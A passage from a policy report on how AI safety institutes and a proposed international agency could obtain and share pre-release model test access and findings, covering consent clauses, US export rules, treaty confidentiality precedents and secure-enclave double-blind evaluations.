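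The agency would also need people who can run the tests. According to Uppsala University (2026), international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency might therefore depend on national institutes for staff and methods even if it had its own logins.

Proposals for an agency also use "access" to mean different things. Belfield means access for testing and thinks independent testers may need the weights themselves. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, means that inspectors know where the largest data centers are and can enter them. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, means helping poorer countries use AI through open models and shared computing power. An agency could have access in Brundage's or Stauffacher's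 sense without ever seeing an unreleased model.

The assumption accurately describes 2026. No international agency was testing unreleased models, and White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, according to Claims Journal. But this is a political situation that a different agreement could change.

### What the agency could read for itself

Besides what institutes pass on, the agency could read whatever developers and institutes publish. System cards describe the developer's own safety tests and sometimes tests by AISI or METR. The agency could also buy access to models on general sale and download open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

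Public sources usually appear on release day or later, too late to provide advance warning. They also tend to leave out details that a reader would need to judge the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria to address this problem for chemical and biological tests. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard.

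More accurately, the agency depends on institutes for unpublished findings and for anything it needs before a model's release. The 2026 record supports this, and also suggests that what is publicly available can shrink, since CAISI stopped publishing its research and the June order cut off foreign users even from a model on general sale.

### How often someone refuses

The three permissions would matter little if developers and governments nearly always granted them, and some evidence suggests that they often do. AISI shared its results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrote a joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3. Developers have also published AISI's findings in their own system cards.

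Requiring the developer's consent for everything also overstates its control, since NIST's consortium contract and the EU's AI Act both seem to allow some sharing without it. D should therefore include findings an institute may share without the developer's consent.

The opposing evidence mostly concerns access to models. Kelly describes Anthropic's September refusal to submit a model to AISI as its second in a month. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that there are fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. AISI reportedly missed two of the five sets of launches from September to mid-November. Refusals were not rare in September, though none has become public since the October reversal.

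No public case seems to exist of a developer refusing an institute's request to share findings. This could mean that developers usually agree, that institutes rarely ask, or that nobody announces refusals. A public log of requests would settle the matter, but none exists.

The 2026 record firmly supports one part of this step, that a government can close the channel by itself, as the US government did in June against the developer's wishes. The record also shows that a developer's cooperation can depend on what its government wants. It contains little evidence of how often developers stop institutes from sharing findings with each other, which may be the most important number for an agency of this kind.

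### What an expert could check from conclusions alone

In the invented example, the agency receives a summary, some scores and a description of the methods. If it only wants to pass on a warning, a competent institute's conclusion may be all it needs. If governments expect it to confirm that conclusion, it needs much more.

| What the agency receives | What a second expert could check | What the expert has to take on trust |
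|---|---|---|
| A pass-or-fail statement | Whether it contradicts other known results | Nearly everything |
| A summary with scores and methods | Whether the tests measure the claimed danger, whether there were enough attempts, and whether the conclusion follows | That the grading was right and the model's tools worked |
| Full transcripts | The grading, refusals, broken tools, and whether an attack works | That the set is complete, and that better prompts would not have got further |

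A pass-or-fail statement doesn't show how hard the testers tried. If a model fails at an attack in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit falls to about 3%. An institute could report "did not succeed" in both cases, and the agency couldn't tell them apart.

A summary with methods exposes this problem if it includes the right details. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for such summaries, includes the languages tested, the prompts used, and whether a model that accepts images received images or only text. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, points out that readers can have everything needed to rerun a test and still be unsure what its score means.

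Transcripts let an expert regrade the answers. This can change the results considerably, as the disagreements between human and automatic graders in the International Network's July 2025 exercise showed. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that the automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which an agency with only the scores would have missed.

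It is easier to check a report that a model has a dangerous capability than a report that it lacks one. If an institute reports that a model wrote a working attack, an expert can confirm this by running the attack from the transcript on a test network. Transcripts cannot prove that the model was unable to write one, because a better prompt might have worked, so the agency needs access to the model to check that claim. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting outside testers keep access to the version they tested after an update replaces it, so that they can repeat earlier tests and catch selective reporting.

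The comparison with nuclear inspection is also weakest here. IAEA inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as samples from the environment around a plant, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. Uppsala University describes this as a change from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?" An agency with only a report on a model cannot check the findings the way a second laboratory can check a uranium result, by measuring the same sample.

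Helping with a test does not solve this problem. Adan and colleagues reviewed the documented roles of all ten members in the network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya's researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise and are credited as co-authors, but the lead institute ran those tasks. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. An agency that helped design tests and then read the results would be in much the same position as Kenya.

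### The case for restricting what the agency gets

More recipients mean more chances of theft, and a stolen file can't be taken back. If each recipient had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one recipient, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty.

An international agency would be a riskier recipient than another friendly institute, because it answers to many governments. Lehane's version would include China. The draft treaty would require its international body to give the United States and China everything it received or generated. American officials who see China as their main rival in AI could reasonably treat a transcript sent to that body as shared with Beijing.

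Confidentiality rules would reduce this concern but not remove it. According to the draft treaty's notes, the IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Even so, Iran wrote to the agency in 2026 to stress that information on its nuclear program must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". A company with a valuable unreleased model would probably be at least as worried.

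Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. A working attack in a transcript can harm anyone who runs the vulnerable software, wherever the transcript came from. Thurnherr adds that leaked results could point rivals or criminals toward lines of research they would not otherwise have thought promising. The techniques that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities would also help someone misuse it.

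Finally, developers might respond to an agency's greater demands by volunteering less, which would shrink H and could leave the agency worse off. Thurnherr notes that an institute may not know what to ask for, so it might not notice what the developer had withheld. Developers are already reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator, according to RUSI, and they might see an international agency the same way.

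### The case for sharing

A model on public sale can reach users in most of the world, along with its flaws, on the same day. A government that learns of a model's new hacking ability from the news has lost the time it could have used to protect its hospitals and power grid. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes does not prepare the United States for a global crisis and weakens the evidence that countries would need during one.

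The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI and found that some of the clearest gaps were in sharing information on risks across borders. Its experts, many of them from Chinese companies and institutes, want countries to coordinate evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". A bare pass or fail from CAISI would not meet that standard, and the United States would presumably not accept one from a Chinese institute either.

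Sharing also helps catch mistakes, such as the mismatch in o1's published scores, which readers could spot only because NIST's summary and the full report were both public. National institutes can also know things that developers don't. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points to their access to national security information, which could change how serious a result looks. Thurnherr warns that if institutes avoid all duplication, nobody may find the errors in a method they all use.

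The countries with no institute have the most to gain. Stauffacher cites a UN count of 118 countries that take part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance, and he argues that most nations will not accept binding rules without a share in the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly proposed a US-led forum that would offer "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" and make the technology available to members that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But a government in Nairobi or Jakarta would have little reason to believe that an American-led analysis of American products was impartial if nobody else could check it.

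The security case seems stronger for logins to unprotected models and for working attacks, because a leak could do great harm and few of the agency's members could use the material well. The case for sharing is much stronger for scores, methods and conclusions, since a competent summary helps an attacker little. The main conflict is over transcripts of dangerous tests, which are the best evidence that a warning is true. A government about to spend heavily on new defenses, or to ask a company to delay a launch, will want to see them.

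## Legal and technical ways to let access or findings travel

An institute that finds a serious danger in an unreleased model may have only a few days to give a useful warning. It therefore needs the developer's consent, clearance under export law and its own government's agreement to share findings before it starts testing. Contracts, export rules and agreements between governments can each provide some of these permissions, and technical arrangements can reduce how much needs permission.

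### Consent in the testing agreement

The simplest contract fix is for the developer to consent to sharing when it signs. The agreement would name the foreign institutes that may receive findings, so the developer could check each one's secrecy rules once. The developer's consent would also protect American officials from liability under the Trade Secrets Act.

A deadline for objections stops a developer from blocking a report by never answering. One version treats silence as consent, but an official who could go to prison for an unauthorized disclosure may not want to rely on a developer's silence. The official is safer if the developer consents when it signs the agreement and keeps a right to object within a few days.

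Under a duty to share severe findings, the institute must send a warning even if it would rather not upset the developer. Recipients could then treat the absence of a warning as some evidence that the institute found nothing severe. Redacted summaries leave out company secrets and working attacks. They work best if the institute writes a shareable version from the start, with enough detail for others to understand and trust the result, as ISED recommends.

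A short clause could combine all four:

> (1) The institute may share its findings with any body listed in Annex A that first promises in writing to keep them confidential and not to use them in enforcement against the company. (2) The institute will show the company each report before sharing it. The company has five working days to mark passages that reveal its trade secrets, with a reason for each. The institute will remove those passages and may share the rest. (3) If the institute finds that a model gives serious help with a mass-casualty attack or an attack on critical infrastructure, it must send the company and the listed bodies a summary within two days. The summary will name the model, the danger and the tests, but leave out working attacks and details of how the model is built. The company may attach a reply. (4) This clause does not cover weights, logins or the company's own documents,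 and it does not replace an export license or a security clearance.

The review can be short because the developer only has to look for its own secrets, and a longer one could make the report useless. Developers would probably still object that five working days is too short just before a launch. In the earlier hypothetical timeline, the report is ready on day 19 and the model goes on sale on day 30. This review would end around day 26, but government clearance would still run until day 33, so the clause alone would not get the report out before launch.

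A company could also mark every page as secret. Requiring it to give reasons discourages this, but someone still has to settle disputes, so the agreement could name an outside lawyer whom both sides accept to do this.

Developers have more reason to worry about false alarms. In June, Amazon's disputed finding about one jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, and under paragraph 3, such findings would go to several governments at once. A developer might reasonably ask for 24 hours to show that a finding is wrong.

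The ban in paragraph 1 on using findings for enforcement would make many developers more willing to sign. It would probably also exclude the EU AI Office, because the Office could hardly promise to ignore evidence that a company has broken the AI Act.

The clause makes written results and some test materials available. The developer could add hosted access by promising each listed institute its own login. No contract can override an export order like the one in June. But an informal request like the one in September has no legal force, and a developer with a binding duty to AISI would have had a reason to decline it.

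### A license for a named evaluator

In its June 26 letter, Commerce exempted named organizations from its order on Mythos 5 after Lutnick decided that safeguards against diversion were adequate. The same method would work for a foreign institute. A new letter would resolve the export-law questions for the transfers it named and, in practice, the US government's objections too.

Axios reports, though, that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so such permission is easy to lose. A developer also can't get a license before an order arrives, because BIS normally returns applications for transactions that don't need a license. An ordinary application filed after an order could take up to 90 days, longer than Anthropic took to replace Mythos 5.1.

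### A standing exception

A license exception is a general permission in the EAR for exports that meet certain conditions. The most relevant here is License Exception GOV, in section 740.11, which covers governments and some international inspectors. The table summarizes the main parts of the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

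| Part of 740.11 | Recipient | Main conditions | Use for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nuclear safeguards | IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body | Goods and software only, for official safeguards work; the recipient must keep control of them | Poor, because weights and technical reports are probably technology |
| (b) US government programs | Partners in a US program with a foreign government or international organization | The program needs a basis in law; a company also needs a contract with a US agency and its written authorization | Could cover joint tests, but companies may not send items controlled over chemical or biological weapons |
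| (c) Cooperating governments | Agencies of listed governments, including Britain's, and of Singapore and Taiwan | Official use inside a cooperating country | Could cover AISI, but not listed hacking technology |
| (d) Chemical inspections | The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Official inspection work, with strict protection of business information | The best model, because it covers technology that inspectors see or hear about |

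CAISI might already be able to use paragraph (b), which lets a US agency send items abroad to carry out a program with a foreign government. Joint testing with AISI could count as such a program. For companies that support the program, an "arrangement" in operation qualifies as well as an agreement in force, so a nonbinding memorandum may be enough. But the exception doesn't override other laws, so CAISI would still have to comply with the Trade Secrets Act.

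Paragraph (c) would be little help to an international agency. A civil international body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, and the rule names the United Nations, the World Bank and the European Aviation Safety Agency as examples that don't qualify. An agency with the same members as the International Network wouldn't qualify because Kenya is not on the list of cooperating governments. ENISA probably wouldn't either, since it is an EU agency like the European Aviation Safety Agency.

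The OPCW's members include China, Russia and Iran, yet paragraph (d) lets its inspectors view American equipment and hear explanations of controlled technology. The exception does not allow them to take samples collected in the United States out of the country. A similar rule for AI could let evaluators use a model and discuss it with its developer while keeping the weights and working attacks in the country.

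An exception for AI evaluators would need to cover technology and hosted use, name the eligible bodies, and include their staff of all nationalities. It would also need to remain valid after BIS issues an is-informed letter. BIS can suspend or revoke permission to use any exception under the general restrictions in the eCFR. The military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited in June allows exceptions only for US government use, so paragraph (c) probably wouldn't have preserved AISI's access. A better exception would stay in force unless BIS named the evaluator it wanted to exclude and gave a reason.

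Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a rule controlling models above a stated technical threshold, using a category meant for newly controlled items. The same rule could include the exception for evaluators.

Australia and Britain already have a partial exception. In April 2024, BIS removed the license requirement for most listed items going to either country, to support their AUKUS defense partnership with the United States. Many technical annexes that would need a license for export elsewhere can therefore probably go to AISI without one. The exception did not apply to the June letter, which covered every foreign person, and it doesn't cover what AISI sends on to Singapore or Geneva.

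### Promises between governments

In an access guarantee, the US government would promise not to stop US developers from giving named foreign institutes early access. It could keep a right to delay access for security reasons, provided it explained the delay in writing and limited it to, say, ten days. The guarantee would address the government's objections, and would also address export law if BIS wrote it into the EAR, but developers could still refuse to give access.

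Britain has no such guarantee. The reported October reversal gave American developers what The Straits Times called "greater latitude" to cooperate with Britain, but the administration could change course again. Two days after the Telegraph first reported the reversal, Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries can promise to share their own findings with each other, but not access to models that American companies control.

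The United States would need a reason to give up this freedom, and Britain could offer to keep sharing the vulnerabilities AISI finds in pre-release tests in return. AISI has found dozens of them so far, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's test as if it had run the test itself, so they need to share only the conclusion. Rasser proposes this as a first step for US allies, followed by common test standards and, much later, aligned export controls. Before that, he wants Congress to create an independent US review agency, with fixed terms for its leaders and written findings, so that allies have something credible to recognize.

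His order for the first two steps may be hard to carry out, because institutes can get different scores from the same model. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to NIST, their experts met weekly and recorded their settings so they could compare how differences in method affected the results. Governments would need at least that much coordination before relying on each other's secret tests, and by relying on them they would lose a second test that might catch a mistake. Britain might be especially reluctant to rely on CAISI's tests, since Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its funding at about a tenth of what AISI spends.

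A treaty could go further and impose secrecy duties on an international agency's staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex that works roughly as follows:

- The OPCW may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and only staff who need that information may see it.
- Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave.
- The inspected country may point out sensitive equipment and documents that have nothing to do with the inspection.
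- If an employee leaks information, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the inspected country's government decides whether to consent to the release of specific information, so a company has no separate veto. National law protects companies instead. The 1998 US law implementing the convention protected confidential business information that the government obtained through the process, and let officials seek a warrant if a plant's owner refused an inspection. An AI treaty backed by similar laws could remove the need for the developer's consent.

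The IAEA's standard nuclear safeguards agreement offers another precedent. It lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back and examine it. An AI agency could likewise read hacking transcripts in a secure room in the United States without taking copies to Geneva. This would give experts access to the test materials they most need to check a warning.

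Chemical inspections are an imperfect comparison. Inspectors can ignore equipment unrelated to the banned activity, but AI testers are looking for abilities that nobody has declared, so it is harder for them to rule anything out as irrelevant. A former AI evaluator could also pass secrets to a rival company more easily than a former inspector could, because a valuable training method can be explained in a single conversation and a chemical plant can't be rebuilt from memory. The secrecy agreements would have to cover such disclosures, and it might be hard to prove that a rival had benefited.

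### Testing where the model already is

Foreign testers can visit the developer or a secured government facility, use the model there, and leave with only the notes their hosts approve. This makes it easier for a developer to allow deep access or show testers an unprotected version. Rasser's proposed agency would have its own secured computing facility for classified work, which could in principle host cleared allied staff.

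Deemed export rules still apply when foreign evaluators test a model on site. The developer may also be able to watch the tests, and a short visit leaves little time to follow up on a surprising result.

With hosted access and logging, the second institute uses the model from its own country through its own account, which the developer can monitor and close. This probably needs no export license unless a special order requires one.

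Testing a hosted model reveals the institute's questions to the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that even if the developer promises not to log the questions, they could end up in a later model's training data and inflate its scores. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets poorly. An institute with classified test questions may therefore be unable to use them on a hosted model.

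### Private tests on a private model

Confidential computing could let an evaluator keep its questions secret while the developer keeps its weights secret. CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to test AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. CAISI has published no results, so the evidence comes from other pilots that used PySyft, OpenMined's software.

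The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it is running. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip. The chip uses this secret to sign a digital fingerprint of the software, which outsiders can compare with the fingerprint of software they trust. A test then works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special control.
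2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint.
3. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads its questions and test code. Either side may hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
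5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the test.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the parties chose.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early pilot in 2024 with OpenMined and staff from AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for both sides' secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was waiting for the computers, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

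In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists Singapore's institute and AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, among the company's partners. AVERI gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's institute used its own private questions on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

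A foreign national institute can therefore run secret tests on an American company's model without receiving a copy. But the pilot was much easier than testing an unreleased frontier model, because it used a small model already on sale and a machine with one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them could reveal details of the model.

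The published accounts give no test scores or prices. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's earlier work, not from the pilot. They found that most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordination. The next test between the same partners should take less effort if they can reuse the paperwork.

An evaluator using an enclave also normally has to trust that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together against it. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and signed the proof of what the enclave was running. Some of its code was also too difficult to open to inspection or restrict to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a government with classified questions might insist on a different cloud company and an independent check.

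Developers who can't see the prompts can't tell whether a tester is using an unprotected model to plan a real attack. One solution is to release only the final score, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes for a future type of secure hardware. But then the evaluator can't read the answers to check whether a tool broke or the grading was wrong.

The same approach might help with transcripts that an institute can't hand over. In an earlier PySyft pilot described by EleutherAI, an outside evaluator wrote code using fake data, and the developer reviewed the code before it ran on private training data. CAISI could let an international agency run its own grading program on secret hacking transcripts and receive only the new scores. The agency could then check the grading without CAISI revealing an attack, though it would still have to trust that the transcripts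 were complete. No one appears to have tried this in a public pilot.

Even an enclave may not avoid a broad license order like the June letter, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes as targeting "mere usage". The letter covered ordinary hosted accounts, which also hide the weights from foreign testers. Commerce could say that a foreign tester who receives answers from the model has used it. The developer could more plausibly argue otherwise if the test returned only a score, but few companies would risk a criminal penalty on that argument.

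Putting the enclave in the tester's country also requires the developer to send the weights abroad. The EAR exclude some encrypted transfers, but the chip must decrypt the weights to run the model, and it is unclear whether the exclusion would still apply. For an American model, the safer choice is an enclave in the United States and a license or exemption that names the evaluator.

The table shows which permissions each arrangement could supply. "Eases" means the arrangement removes some reasons to refuse but leaves the decision with the same party.

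| Arrangement | Developer's consent | Export law | Government's objections | Transfers it could open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance consent, with a deadline for objections | Supplies | No effect | No effect | Written results and some test materials | The developer may refuse to sign or mark too much as secret |
| Duty to share severe findings | Supplies | No effect | No effect | Short warnings | Disputes over what is severe |
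| Redacted summary | Eases | Often avoids the need for a license | Eases | Written results | The recipient can check little |
| License or exemption for a named evaluator | No effect | Supplies | Supplies while it lasts | Any transfer it names | Commerce can withdraw it |
| Standing export exception | No effect | Supplies | Eases | Any transfer it covers | BIS can suspend it or send a letter |
| Access guarantee | No effect | Only if BIS changes its rules | Supplies | Hosted access before release | A later government may abandon it |
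| Mutual recognition | Needed only for the conclusion | Usually no license needed | Supplies for the conclusion | A written conclusion | Nobody repeats the test |
| Treaty with secrecy duties | Can replace it, with national laws | Needs a matching exception | Supplies, within the treaty's limits | Test materials and written results | Slow to agree, and leaks are hard to prove |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Eases | Still applies | Eases | Hosted access and reading of test materials | Little time, and the developer may see the tests |
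| Hosted access with logging | Eases | Probably no license without a special order | No effect | Hosted access | Reveals the evaluator's questions |
| Secure enclave | Eases | Probably no license if it stays in the US and there is no special order | Eases | Hosted access with private tests | Unproven on the largest models |
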